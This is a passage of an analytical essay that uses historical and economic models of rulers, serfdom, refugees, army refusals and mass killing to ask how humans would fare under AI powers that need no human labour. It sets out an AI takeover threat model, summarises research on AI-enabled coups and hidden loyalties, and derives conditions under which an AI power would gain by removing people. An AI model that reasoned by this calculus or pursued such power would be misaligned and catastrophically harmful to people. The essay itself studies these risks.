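The most a ruler will concede to his subjects is what it would cost him to do without them. Suppose he needs N units of money or military service, and each unit costs him p more from another source than from willing subjects. Then he will make concessions that cost him up to

N × p

For example, if he needs 100 units and p is 0.3, he will concede up to 30. If a war raises his needs to 1,000 units, he will concede up to 300. Foreign loans, guano income, and tax officials who can collect money without the help of nobles and towns all reduce p. Subjects may get much less than this maximum, since they also have to agree among themselves to hold out for it.

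An AI power that pays for war with the output of its own machines, and uses machines to fight, has a p of zero. It gains nothing by offering people a bargain, however dangerous its rivals are. War would still increase its need for weapons, but people would not supply them. So people would lose the political benefit that European townspeople and conscripts got from rivalry between states, but they would also escape conscription and war taxes, which were a large part of the burden of that rivalry.

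If machines were merely cheaper than people for most purposes, the result would be less clear. With p at 0.03 and a need for 1,000 units, an AI power would concede up to 30, as much as the ruler in the first example. Intense rivalry could make even slightly useful people worth bargaining with. But rivalry would also make substitutes for people more valuable, just as the cost of war encouraged European kings to find ways around their parliaments. People might therefore have a strong bargaining position for only a short time.

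Anything people won while an AI power still needed their help would have to be hard to take back. The AI power could ignore a human council once it no longer needed the council's help, much as kings ignored parliaments that could only say no. People would be better protected if they controlled something the AI power depended on, such as its electricity supply, but only until it built its own supply.

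## What subjects gained by leaving or refusing to obey

Taxpayers and soldiers could bargain because a ruler at war wanted their money or service. Subjects could also withhold their presence or their obedience, which were more basic. They could move to another ruler's territory or to land no ruler controlled, which social scientists call exit, or they could stay and refuse to obey. Even a peasant with no vote or savings could do either, although both could be dangerous.

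### Rulers who wanted more people

In the third century BCE, the kingdom of Qin in western China had more land than its people could farm, while its eastern neighbours, the three Jin states, were crowded. The Chinese Text Project's *Encouragement of Immigration*, a translated chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang*, contains an adviser's proposal that the king offer immigrants land, houses, and three generations of exemption from taxes and military service. The newcomers would farm while the old population fought, so Qin could go to war without losing a harvest. The adviser expected to gain a million workers, and argued that drawing people away from the Jin states would hurt them as much as a defeat in battle.

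The book is named after Shang Yang, a Qin minister, but Tong (2016), in *On the composition of the "Attracting the people" chapter of the Book*, attributes the chapter to a follower writing after 260 BCE, at least 78 years after Shang Yang's death. The chapter is a proposal, so it is evidence of what a ruler short of people might offer, not of what migrants received. Qin's officials opposed it because they thought the state was strong from working people hard and seldom excusing anyone from taxes. The adviser was also generous only to people who moved to Qin. If a state refused to submit, the adviser wanted Qin's army to keep that state's farmers from planting in spring and seize whatever they harvested in autumn.

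### Rulers who tied people down

A ruler short of people could also forbid them to leave. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) explains Russian serfdom this way. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars. Taxes could not pay for the army, so the government gave its servicemen estates to support them. But an estate without peasants earned nothing, and peasants were leaving for the better soil that Russia had conquered along the Volga. Great magnates lured away many of those who remained with privileges and protection that ordinary servicemen could not match. The servicemen wanted the government to stop peasants from moving, and in the century after 1550 it gradually did, turning free peasants into serfs.

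Domar argues that where land is plentiful, people can farm for themselves, so a landlord has to pay a worker nearly everything the worker produces. Free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can therefore never exist together, although any two can. Once peasants cannot move, landlords no longer have to compete for them and can take everything above subsistence. In Russia this was a lot, since serfs survived while working for themselves half the time or less. War between rival states, which had helped some German townspeople to elect their councils, contributed to Russian peasants losing their freedom to move.

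Domar expected that owning people would become pointless once labor was abundant, because wages would fall until a free worker cost hardly more than a slave. Slaves would then "become free provided they stay poor."

This theory has trouble with England. The Black Death of the fourteenth century made workers scarce there, yet serfdom did not return. Domar suggested that English landowners were too divided to demand it, because those who had lost the most workers wanted to attract other landowners' peasants. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offer an economic explanation. In their model, an employer decides how much to spend on coercion, which they call "guns" but which also includes guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. A worker who rejects the job gets

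ū − g

where ū is what the worker could earn elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can do before the worker escapes. A worker who accepts chooses an effort a, which is also the probability that the work succeeds. The employer pays a wage only if it does.

One more unit of coercion, g, makes refusing one unit worse for the worker, so the employer can offer a wage one unit lower. He pays this wage with probability a, so the extra unit saves him a on average, and he increases coercion until the next unit costs that much. Because a rises with the worker's effort, the harder the employer wants people to work, the more he spends on forcing them to accept his terms. One result is that workers are worse off with a more productive employer, the reverse of what economists usually expect in a free labour market.

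In this model, a shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which makes their effort more valuable and encourages coercion. It also raises the value of their alternatives, ū, which discourages coercion. Coercion increases if the value of a successful worker's output rises by more than ū does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crop is worth 100 and a worker could get 40 elsewhere, a gap of 60. Then a plague kills much of the population. In a region with few towns, the crop's value rises to 130 but the worker's alternative rises only to 50, so the gap widens to 80 and landlords use more force. In a region where town employers need workers, the crop's value rises to 110 and the alternative to 70, so the gap narrows to 40 and landlords use less force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think something like this may explain why serfdom grew in eastern Europe as its population fell, while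 it declined in the west.

Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right* tested these ideas on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. Villages with more land per worker suffered more coercion on balance, as Domar would have predicted, though the effect weakened as land grew more plentiful. All these villages were already under serfdom, so the result is better evidence of how hard lords pressed their serfs than of why serfdom began.

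An AI power that has no use for human work has no reason to offer workers land and tax exemptions, and no reason to force anyone to work. Freedom from forced labour could be a large gain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that force or the threat of it lay behind most labour transactions for most of human history, and they cite an estimate of more than 12 million forced labourers in the world today. People whom nobody needs would be free in Domar's sense, but they would stay poor unless they could support themselves on land that no AI power wanted.

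### When no ruler wants newcomers

Subjects who leave gain a refuge, and those who stay can threaten to leave. A ruler who fears losing subjects may treat them better, but the threat doesn't work on a ruler who would be glad to see them go.

According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Emigration and the Evian Conference*, the Nazi regime set out between 1933 and 1941 to make life so hard for Germany's Jews that they would leave. It also kept most of their property, so they had less to offer any country that might take them. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Evian in France to discuss the refugees. Most expressed sympathy and explained why their own country could not take more.

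Some of the reasons countries gave at the 1938 Evian Conference for not admitting refugees concerned work. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Evian Conference* recounts that Canada mentioned unemployment. Jewish Virtual Library's *German Paper Ridicules Evian Conference* reproduces a hostile German newspaper report, which noted that South American delegates would accept farmers but not merchants and city intellectuals. Other reasons had nothing to do with work. About Holocaust's *Why did the 1938 Evian Conference on refugees achieve nothing* quotes the Australian delegate, who said that his country had "no real racial problem" and did not want to import one. Merchants and intellectuals are productive, so Evian is not a clear example of refugees whose work was useless. Prejudice could make governments turn away people who would have been useful.

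Only the Dominican Republic offered to take more refugees. Its dictator, Rafael Trujillo, wanted white settlers and their money, and hoped to repair his reputation after his government massacred Black Haitians the year before. He offered places for up to 100,000 people, but according to Consider the Source NY's *Evian Conference 1938*, only 700 to 800 arrived.

Even so, more than 60 percent of German and Austrian Jews got out. The United States admitted more than 100,000 Jewish refugees by 1940. Congress never raised the quotas, and 71 percent of Americans polled in late 1938 opposed raising them, but officials made sure that refugees received all the visas the existing quotas allowed. Having many states to flee to therefore saved many people whom few governments were eager to admit. But about 100,000 refugees went to European countries that Germany later overran, and many of them died in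 the Holocaust.

Governments now sometimes pay one another to keep refugees. In March 2016 the European Union agreed to provide up to €6 billion to support refugees in Turkey, and Turkey agreed to take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands. In April 2022 Britain made a deal to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. By the time a new British government abandoned the plan in July 2024, Britain had paid Rwanda £290 million and four people had gone, all volunteers. In 2025 Australia agreed to pay the Pacific island state of Nauru A$408 million upfront and about A$70 million a year to take people Australia wanted to deport but could not send home.

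The same governments were competing for other migrants, as Qin had, but with work permits instead of fields and houses. Less than seven weeks after the Rwanda deal, Britain opened a visa for recent graduates of leading foreign universities, who didn't need a job offer. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to people who already held American visas for skilled workers, and received the maximum of 10,000 applications within about two days.

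Qin's plan rewarded the migrants themselves, while the refugee deals paid another government, which also gained the bargaining power. When Turkey wanted more European support in 2020, it stopped preventing refugees from travelling to the Greek border. The refugees were valuable to Turkey only because Europe did not want them. Europe paid because its voters, judges and laws ruled out some cheaper and crueller ways of keeping people away. An AI power without such restraints might see no reason to pay anyone.

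So rivalry among AI powers would not by itself make leaving worth much. Someone fleeing one power would need another that was willing to spare some land or that left it unguarded. People might find such a place more easily among several powers than under one, since only one of the several would have to be indifferent or kind. But threatening to go there would not get them better treatment at home.

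### Obedience as a saving on force

People who could not leave might still refuse to pay taxes, report for service or follow the law. A ruler can try to force them, but that costs more than governing subjects and officials who think they ought to obey. Political scientists call this belief legitimacy. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) explains that governments without legitimacy have to spend more on watching and punishing people.

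Most obedience is partly free and partly forced. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) calls compliance quasi-voluntary when the law requires it but people comply because they have confidence in the government and feel an obligation. People who think a government both untrustworthy and illegitimate will obey only under coercion. Those who think it trustworthy will obey if it also makes others do their share, and those who think it legitimate as well will obey without coercion or that assurance about others. For Levi, a trustworthy government keeps its promises, makes decisions fairly and delivers services, so a ruler who wants obedience with little coercion has a reason to do these things. Britons accepted their first income tax only once they were convinced that the money would reach the treasury and not officials' pockets.

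Levi and colleagues looked for this connection in a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. People who thought their government effective and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The survey measured willingness rather than behaviour, as Levi later acknowledged. Her research on military service comes closer to behaviour. In both world wars, French-speaking Canadians resisted serving while many English speakers volunteered. The French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises about their language, and feared officers would give orders only in English.

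A ruler will spend no more on earning obedience than he saves on force. Suppose he has a million subjects and must spend 20 a year watching and coercing each one who will not obey willingly. If honest officials and fair courts would raise the willing share from 50 to 80 percent, they would save him 6 million a year, and he would spend up to that much on them. If automated surveillance lowers the cost of coercion from 20 to 0.2 per person, the same officials and courts would save him only 60,000 a year. He might then let the courts decay even though he still wants everyone to obey.

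An AI power might also want much less obedience. It would lose nothing if people refused to work or pay taxes, although it would still want them not to sabotage its machines. And legitimacy never guaranteed good treatment. Levi and colleagues note that governments have often used it to win support for morally dubious policies.

### Soldiers who refused

A ruler can coerce unwilling subjects only as long as soldiers and police carry out the orders. During the revolution of 1905, the garrison of the Russian capital stayed loyal, and *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* credits this loyalty with saving the monarchy of Nicholas II. In February 1917, crowds in the same city demanded bread. The garrison helped contain them for several days, until some units refused to leave their barracks and joined the uprising. Other units followed one after another, and Nicholas lost his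 throne.

Something similar happened in Bangladesh in 2024, after the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, imposed a curfew to stop mass protests. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports, citing two serving officers, that the army chief and his generals decided at a meeting that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. The army chief then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. The next day, thousands of protesters defied the curfew and stormed her residence, and she resigned after 15 years in power and left by helicopter (Michigan Public, 2024). People had already died in the crackdown before the generals made their decision.

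Rulers know that soldiers may hesitate to shoot their neighbours, and some look for fighters who will not. During protests in Iran in January 2026, Fox News' *Opposition group claims protesters have taken over 2 cities in Iran* reported that about 850 fighters from Hezbollah and other allied groups had crossed into the country to help suppress them. The Jerusalem Post quoted a CNN report that put the number of Iraqi militiamen alone at nearly 5,000. An adviser to Iraq's prime minister denied this and called the reports "misleading" in The New Region's *Iraqi fighters role in Iran protest crackdown ‘misleading,’ official says* (2026). An analyst quoted by Fox News said that Iran outsources repression to militias that share its ideology. This would explain why foreign fighters might be useful, but it is not evidence that Iranian troops were about to refuse orders.

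China in 1989 is a firmer example of a government getting around a refusal. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him and sent the 38th Army in under someone else, together with units from distant parts of the country. His refusal made little difference because the government could find others to replace him, whereas in Bangladesh the generals refused together and Hasina had nobody else to call on.

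### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could give rulers an unlimited supply of replacements for the people they depend on. Even dictators have so far needed soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and these people can withdraw their help. If AI systems could do all of this work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize and hold power without that help.

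Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a loyalty that stayed hidden until the armed forces and government depended on them. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that was exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems in government and the military obey the law instead of individual leaders and refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend that outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties and that no small group have the most capable systems to itself.

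These proposals would build machines that can refuse orders, as soldiers can. They might work well against a human plotter, provided that the machines' training is reliable and nobody can secretly alter it. Another safeguard is that most armies could not replace their soldiers quickly, so the soldiers might notice and object while they still had the weapons. Competition between states weakens this safeguard, because a government that fears its neighbour has a reason to automate its army that is unrelated to any coup.

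Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use AI to take power. A misaligned AI power would be the ruler itself, and its soldiers might be copies of it. It might still have to worry about whether its subordinate systems would obey, but their disobedience would protect people only if those systems cared what happened to people. The soldiers of Petrograd sided with a crowd that wanted bread and included people much like themselves.

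### What AI powers might still want from people

AI powers might need recognition from one another, because a ruler's control of a territory is more secure if other rulers accept its borders and honour its agreements. Stinchcombe's point that authority rests on other power-holders would apply to machines as well. If one AI power cared about people, perhaps because of how its developers had trained it, it could refuse to recognise or trade with others that mistreated them. People might benefit a great deal from this, but it would not give them bargaining power, because they could not grant or withhold recognition themselves. Indigenous nations that bargained between European empires, by contrast, had trade and warriors to offer. People could bargain over recognition only while they still controlled some states with armies or industries that AI powers cared about.

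People would have bargaining power as long as an AI power still needed them to run its power stations or ports, but their shares would be unequal. A few thousand engineers might matter enormously while most people had little to withhold, and the AI power could offer safety or wealth to those engineers alone. It would need only enough of them to accept its terms, just as Chinese leaders needed only to find another commander. The rest of the population would gain if the engineers refused together and asked for something on everyone's behalf, as soldiers did when they would not fire on a crowd.

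## When a ruler gains by killing or expelling people

Soldiers can save a crowd by refusing to fire on it, but rulers with more willing soldiers have sometimes killed a whole group of subjects or driven it out of the country. Mass killing is the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat. Anderton and Brauer (2021) conservatively estimate in *Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention* that mass atrocities have killed about 100 million people since 1900. These atrocities happened in war and in peace, and under various systems of government.

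Olson's stationary bandit would compare what he gets from a group with what the group's land would be worth to him without them. A ruler who could lose power to the group also has to consider what he must give them to prevent a revolt.

### The price of keeping people quiet

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models this choice. A country has two groups, one of which rules. Each year the country earns a resource income R, for example from oil, and each person produces β. The ruling group has Nj members and the ruled group has Ni, for a total of N. If the ruled group revolts, the war costs d, and the group's chance of winning equals its share of the population. As in Thompson's example, δ is the present value of one unit received next year.

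Suppose nothing limits the rulers' power, so they can break any promise and kill or expel the ruled group whenever they like. The ruled group will stay quiet only if the rulers promise it at least as much as it could expect from a revolt. The rulers will keep that promise only if doing so is better for them than killing or expelling the group.

The condition for peace can be derived as follows. If the rebels win, they take that year's income, less the cost of the war. Suppose they then remove the old ruling group, so that in every later year they have the resource income and their own output. One unit a year, starting next year, is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so victory is worth

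W = R + βN − d + δ(R + βNi)/(1 − δ)

The rebels win with probability Ni/N and get nothing if they lose, so the rulers have to promise them payments worth W × Ni/N. By killing the ruled group after this year's harvest, the rulers would save all these payments and lose the group's output from next year onwards. Peace lasts only if the payments are worth less than that output:

W × Ni/N < δβNi/(1 − δ)

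Cancelling Ni, substituting for W and rearranging gives a limit on resource income:

R < (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβNj

Above this limit, no promise the rulers could keep would prevent a revolt. The limit includes the rulers' own output, βNj, because rebels who removed the ruling group would lose that output, which makes winning less attractive.

Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, d is 50 and δ is 0.9. If each person produces 1, the country is peaceful as long as its resource income, R, stays within a limit of 40. If each person produces 0.2, the limit falls to 12. A country with a resource income of 20 would therefore be peaceful in the first case but not in the second.

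| Output per person (β) | Payments needed to prevent revolt | Output lost by killing | Limit on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 450 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 130 | 90 | 12 |

When people produce less, a ruler can pay them less not to rebel, because they would gain less from a successful rebellion. But they still have a claim on the oil, which doesn't shrink with their output. So in the table, the payments fall by a little under two thirds while output falls by four fifths.

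Sparta's helots were at the productive end of this scale. They were unfree farmers who outnumbered the Spartans and sometimes rebelled, and the Spartans terrorised and murdered them. But Spartan citizens lived on what the helots grew, so if they had exterminated the helots, they would have had to farm the land themselves.

The limit on R also depends on the size of the ruling group. If each person produces 1 and the rulers make up 80 of the 100 people, the limit is 67. If they make up only 20, it is 13, because the majority has a good chance of winning and demands more to stay quiet. This fits the political scientist Barbara Harff's finding that genocide was more likely where the ruling elite came from an ethnic minority. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler 2016) reports this finding in a survey of the statistical research.

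Patience also changes the result. With two groups of equal size, low productivity makes peace harder to keep only if δ is above two thirds. If δ is 0.5, the limit on R is 0 when people produce 1 each and 20 when they produce 0.2. Impatient groups care mainly about this year's income, all of which goes to the winner of a war, so higher output makes war more rewarding. They give little weight to what the dead would have produced later. The patience that Thompson expects of AI systems helps people whom such systems could tax, but in this model it increases the danger to people who produce little.

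### Rules that make each person expensive

Few rulers can divide a country's income however they like. A constitution, an election or foreign pressure may require them to give a group a share that depends on its size. In a 2010 draft of *Strategic Mass Killings*, the same economists show that such a rule can give a regime a reason to kill people it would otherwise only have discriminated against.

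Suppose oil brings in 100 a year and the ruled group must receive a share equal to its share of the population. The group has 50 of the country's 100 people, so it receives 50. If the rulers kill or expel 25 of its members, the group becomes a third of the remaining population and its share of the oil falls to about 33. The rulers gain about 17 a year, unless the 25 people had been bringing them more than that or the killing itself was costly enough to outweigh the gain. The model treats killing and expulsion alike because both make the group smaller.

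The draft uses Darfur, in western Sudan, as an example. Government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians there in 2003. Estimates of the deaths range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million people fled, out of a population of about 6.5 million. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer at the time, while its people's productivity stayed very low. Peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, which would have made a group's size matter more. It was also becoming clear that other countries would hesitate to intervene. Because all of these conditions were present at once, we cannot tell from this case alone which of them mattered.

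In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (2016), Esteban, Morelli and Rohner warn that nobody can judge minimum standards for defeated minorities without considering a country's economy and social divisions. The same problem could arise for people under AI powers. A treaty that guaranteed every living person a fixed income from an AI power's output would give that power a reason to want fewer people. A fixed sum for humanity as a whole would remove the gain from killing some people, but not the gain from killing everyone. Either treaty would need someone able to enforce it.

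### People who produce nothing

Esteban and colleagues assume that everyone in the country is equally productive and that a group's strength depends on its numbers. Neither assumption fits a country where an AI power's machines do the work and the fighting. The following argument extends their model and is not one of their results.

Let the people under an AI power produce b each, and let their chance of overthrowing it be q, however many of them there are. W is again what victory would be worth to them. Let L stand for the present value of the land and supplies they use, and K for everything that makes removing them unattractive, including the expense, the reaction of other powers and any wish the AI power has to keep them alive. It then gains by removing them if

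qW + L > δbNi/(1 − δ) + K

If people produce nothing, the output term on the right-hand side is zero. The AI power then gets nothing in return for the resources it uses to keep them quiet, and it is better off killing them unless K is large enough.

Suppose W is 10,000 and people have one chance in a thousand of winning. The AI power must then pay them 10 to keep them quiet, so it gains by removing them whenever K is below 10, even if nobody wants their land. An AI power with ten times as much to lose would have to pay about 100, so it would gain by removing them even at higher values of K. If people have no chance of winning, the payment falls to zero, and if their land is also worthless, the AI power gains nothing either way. Any K slightly above zero would then be enough to save them, whether it came from the cost of the weapons or a faint preference for leaving people alive.

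People would be safer with no chance of winning than with a small one only if the AI power could strike before they could respond. If an attack would set off the revolt, the AI power would risk losing everything with probability q, and K must include this risk. Since the AI power has at least as much to lose as the rebels have to gain, it would expect to lose at least as much by attacking as it would save in payments. So people's ability to fight back would protect them if it could survive a surprise attack, but could endanger them if it couldn't.

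The model also overstates how much people would demand. In the model, the ruled group has only what the rulers pay it, but people who could feed themselves would have something to lose in a hopeless revolt. Someone with a farm, a family and one chance in a thousand of winning would probably stay quiet even if the rulers paid nothing. The farm would still take up land, though, and L may be the larger danger to people who could never win.

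### Where mass killings have happened

The 2010 draft cites a count of about 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War that killed between 12 and 25 million civilians. According to the 2016 chapter by Esteban and colleagues, the risk was highest in polarised countries (those divided into a few large groups, as in the model) with low productivity and heavy dependence on natural resources.

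Hoeffler describes the published article's statistical tests, which cover the world from 1960 to 2007. Countries that earned a lot from oil or produced diamonds were more prone to mass killing. Income per head and trade were also statistically significant. The level of democracy was not reliably related to the risk, although several earlier studies had found democracies safer. The strongest predictors included civil war and a mass killing in the previous year.

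The article also compares ethnic groups within countries. A group was more likely to suffer mass killing if its home region produced oil or diamonds, or if the soil there was good. The oil and diamond results fit the model. Good soil can also make people targets, as it did in some settler colonies, because whoever kills them can take the land and keep its fertility. Farmers on good soil produce more, but this protects them only to the extent that the output would be lost without them.

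National income is a poor measure of β for a similar reason. Income per head includes oil money, so it can be high even where people's work yields little. Higher income also goes with democracy, disciplined armies and working courts, any of which might prevent killing. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) used data going back to 1820 and found massacres most likely at intermediate incomes. Hoeffler notes that when the paper left out the nineteenth century, it found that the risk simply fell as income rose. She considers the evidence that richer countries are safer to be weak.

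Researchers also disagree about natural resources. Hoeffler reports that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant relationship between resource income and genocide from 1960 to 1999. She adds that material interest explains killings by governments better than killings by rebels, since oil companies usually work with governments and stay out of rebel territory. How much this matters depends on which killings one counts. Recent data suggest that opposition groups in Africa kill more civilians than government forces do, but the 2010 draft notes that governments have done almost all of the killing on the largest scale.

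None of these comparisons can show that resources or low productivity caused the killing. Atrocities make countries poorer, and the poverty may lead to further atrocities. Atrocities and civil war can also each lead to the other. Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2020) found that when a state targets the civilians of an ethnic group, the group becomes more likely to take part in a civil war. Hoeffler therefore refers to correlates of mass atrocities rather than causes.

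### Fighters who can do without civilians

Low output per person is only an indirect sign that a ruler can do without people. Research on how armed groups fund their wars offers more direct evidence. Fighters often depend on civilians for recruits, food, shelter and information, which gives them a reason not to kill those civilians. Money from abroad makes fighters less dependent on them.

In a study that Hoeffler surveys, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood found that rebels funded by foreign states committed more violence against civilians. The violence was lower when the backer was a democracy, and many democracies have strong human rights lobbies. Rebels with several backers committed more, apparently because no single backer could restrain them. This counts slightly against rivalry between powers. A patron who cares about civilians can threaten to withdraw support, but the threat is weak if the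 rebels can get money elsewhere.

Income from natural resources had less consistent effects. Wood found that rebels who lived off gemstones or illegal drugs were no more violent towards civilians than others. Querido found that African governments with alluvial diamonds or oil were more likely to commit atrocities. Azam and Hoeffler, who used refugee numbers as a sign of violence, found more refugees in African countries that received more foreign aid. They suggested that governments with aid money could afford to terrorise civilians, but donors may also have sent more aid to countries where people were already being killed.

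Together, these studies make it plausible that needing civilians restrains fighters, though far from completely. Rebels who depend on civilians also kill them to punish informers or force others to join. People might escape some of this violence under an AI power that wanted neither recruits nor information from them.

Civilians can also be in danger because they are useful to the other side. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found mass killing much more likely in guerrilla wars. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often depend on local people for supplies, so governments attack the people instead. The risk was greatest where the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime. If rival AI powers still needed people to run ports or power stations, each would have a similar reason to attack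 the people who worked for the other. People who were useless to every power would not face this particular danger.

### Killing that brings no gain

Ideology is the hardest part of this history to explain by what rulers gain and lose. Harff found that the probability of genocide was highest in autocracies whose elites either represented an ethnic minority or promoted an ideology that excluded some groups from the nation. By the political scientist Rudolph Rummel's count, communist, fascist, militarist and Islamist regimes killed 82 percent of the people murdered by governments in the twentieth century. Esteban and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that the governments of Stalin's Soviet Union and Cambodia committed mass killings without facing armed opposition. Many of the victims were peasants, whose harvests those governments needed.

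But the role of group hatred is easy to overstate. *Draining the Sea* found no evidence that wars over identity were more likely than others to involve mass killing. In Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of the Tutsi minority in 1994, about a tenth of the killers were responsible for 83 percent of the deaths, by one estimate. In one north-western community that researchers surveyed before and after the genocide, about 5 percent of the people had died, although the first survey had identified only one person as Tutsi. Many of the dead had owned more land than their neighbours or had a reputation as troublemakers.

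Some survivors did profit from the killing in Rwanda. *The Legacy of Political Mass Killings* (2013) compares villages that could receive a radio station inciting the murders with villages that could not. Where the broadcasts led to more killing, households had higher living standards six years later. This shows that people could gain from the killing, but not that the leaders planned the genocide for that reason. They may have chosen their victims for ideological reasons, while the prospect of land and loot helped them recruit killers.

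According to the political scientist John Mueller, leaders in Rwanda and Bosnia found it difficult to get regular soldiers to kill civilians, so they recruited thugs, some of them released from prison for the purpose. An AI power might have no ideology that singled out a group for hatred, but it would have no trouble finding killers if its machines obeyed it.

### Civil wars and wars between states

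If a ruler gains from killing people mainly because they have a claim on the same income, mass killing should be more common within countries than between them. The 2010 draft reports that 50 of the 152 civil wars fought between 1960 and 2000 included mass killings, while none of the 23 wars between states did. If wars between states had carried the same risk as civil wars, the chance of seeing no mass killings in any of the 23 would have been about one in 10,000.

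In a civil war, the two sides fight over how to share one country's income, so making the other group smaller permanently increases the winner's share. A state that defeats its neighbour does not have to share a budget with the neighbour's people afterwards, and no government above the two states divides money according to population. Killing the neighbour's civilians therefore brings no lasting gain of this kind.

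The only exception since the Second World War in the draft's sources is the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, which falls outside the comparison period. It was also partly a civil war, because two Korean governments each claimed the whole country.

The guerrilla explanation fits the same numbers. Many civil wars involve guerrillas who live among civilians, while regular armies with their own supplies fight most wars between states. The comparison alone cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be.

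The zero also depends on the period and on a high threshold, since *Draining the Sea*, the source of the data on mass killings, counts only cases with at least 50,000 deaths. Interstate wars look much worse over a longer period and with a broader definition. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) studied interstate wars between 1816 and 2003 and found that attackers were more likely to target civilians when they meant to annex territory. Those civilians could threaten the invading army immediately and might rebel later. This fits the model quite well, because annexation turns foreigners into subjects, and the conqueror will have to share a country with them.

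A division into civil and interstate wars also leaves out colonial wars. According to *Civilized Barbarism*, most studies of wartime harm to civilians overlook these wars, even though they were bloody. *Draining the Sea* included them but pooled them with other wars, and did not examine what leads armies to target civilians in colonial settings specifically.

Agreements to protect civilians do not seem to have made much difference in wars between states. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006), a study of interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians.

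A war between AI powers might not resemble the 23 interstate wars in which nobody committed mass killings. The safest civilians in those wars lived in countries that the enemy did not intend to keep, whereas AI powers fighting over land, energy or minerals would intend to keep what they took. The people living there would be in the position of Downes's annexed populations. A single AI power, or several at peace, would not be conquering territory, but everyone would already live on land that an AI power held. Anyone who could still enforce a claim to part of that power's income would be an expense it could avoid by killing them.

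## Peoples whose land was wanted and whose labour was not

Many of the Europeans who settled in Australia and North America wanted land to farm themselves or with workers they brought from elsewhere. They had little use for the people already living there. Their colonies are the largest historical test of how people fare when someone stronger wants their land and nothing else from them.

### Land or labour

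The historian Patrick Wolfe gave the best-known account of these colonies in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). *Settler Colonialism and Beyond* (Greer, 2019) summarises his contrast between British India and Australia. In India, a small number of colonisers ruled a large population and exploited its labour. In Australia, Europeans came in larger numbers, intended to stay, and wanted the country entirely for themselves. Wolfe concluded that settler colonies follow a "logic of elimination", meaning that their laws, institutions and beliefs go on removing native people from the land long after the first invasion.

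Elimination in this sense can include genocide but doesn't have to. As USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* explains, the United Nations definition of genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and at least one of five kinds of act. Wolfe's term also covers forcing people to move elsewhere and absorbing them into settler society, because both free the land. Canada's Indian Act of 1876, for example, offered citizenship to "qualified" Indians, who would take a portion of reserve land with them into the settlers' property system. If everyone had accepted, the reserves would have disappeared without anyone being killed, but Indigenous people unanimously rejected the offer.

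A power that wants only land may not care whether the people on it die, leave or assimilate, so its choice depends on how difficult or expensive each would be and on any scruples it has. Assimilation is possible only if there is a society for people to join. An AI power might have no such society, which would leave only death or expulsion.

Wolfe also thought that native people in a settler colony had lost the means of resistance that peasants and conscripts had elsewhere. In a 1999 passage quoted in Davies's *The World Turned Outside In* (2023), he wrote that "it is not the colonist but the native who is superfluous". A strike achieves nothing when nobody wants the strikers' work, so Wolfe believed that native people could fight back only through ideas. Davies calls this conclusion overhasty, since people with no labour to withhold may still have other kinds of power.

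### California

California's Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1873, according to UCLA's *An American Genocide*, which introduces the historian Benjamin Madley's book of the same name. The Gold Rush brought many newcomers and stirred up vigilante violence. Madley estimates that vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers killed 9,000 to 16,000 Indians, and probably many more. Newsweek's *California Slaughter* (2016) retells a case from his book in which four white ranchers tracked a band of Yana to a cave and killed thirty of them, including children.

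Even the higher estimate of killings equals only about 13 percent of the fall in population. Disease, exposure, starvation and dislocation account for much of the rest. The demand for land contributed to these too, since people driven away from their sources of food were more likely to go hungry and fall ill. People who want land can therefore cause many more deaths than they intend.

Those who gained from the killing also bore little of its danger or expense. In one conflict the militia suffered a single casualty while hundreds of Indians died. The state spent about $1.7 million on the killing, according to Blakemore, writing for History.com. Ranchers and miners could thus have land cleared partly at taxpayers' expense, and some may have wanted removals they would not have paid for themselves.

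But some settlers in California did want Indians to work for them, so it is not a pure case of unwanted labour. Madley also lists abductions and forced labour among the causes of the decline. This demand for labour did little to protect Indians as a whole.

### A colony that lived on native work

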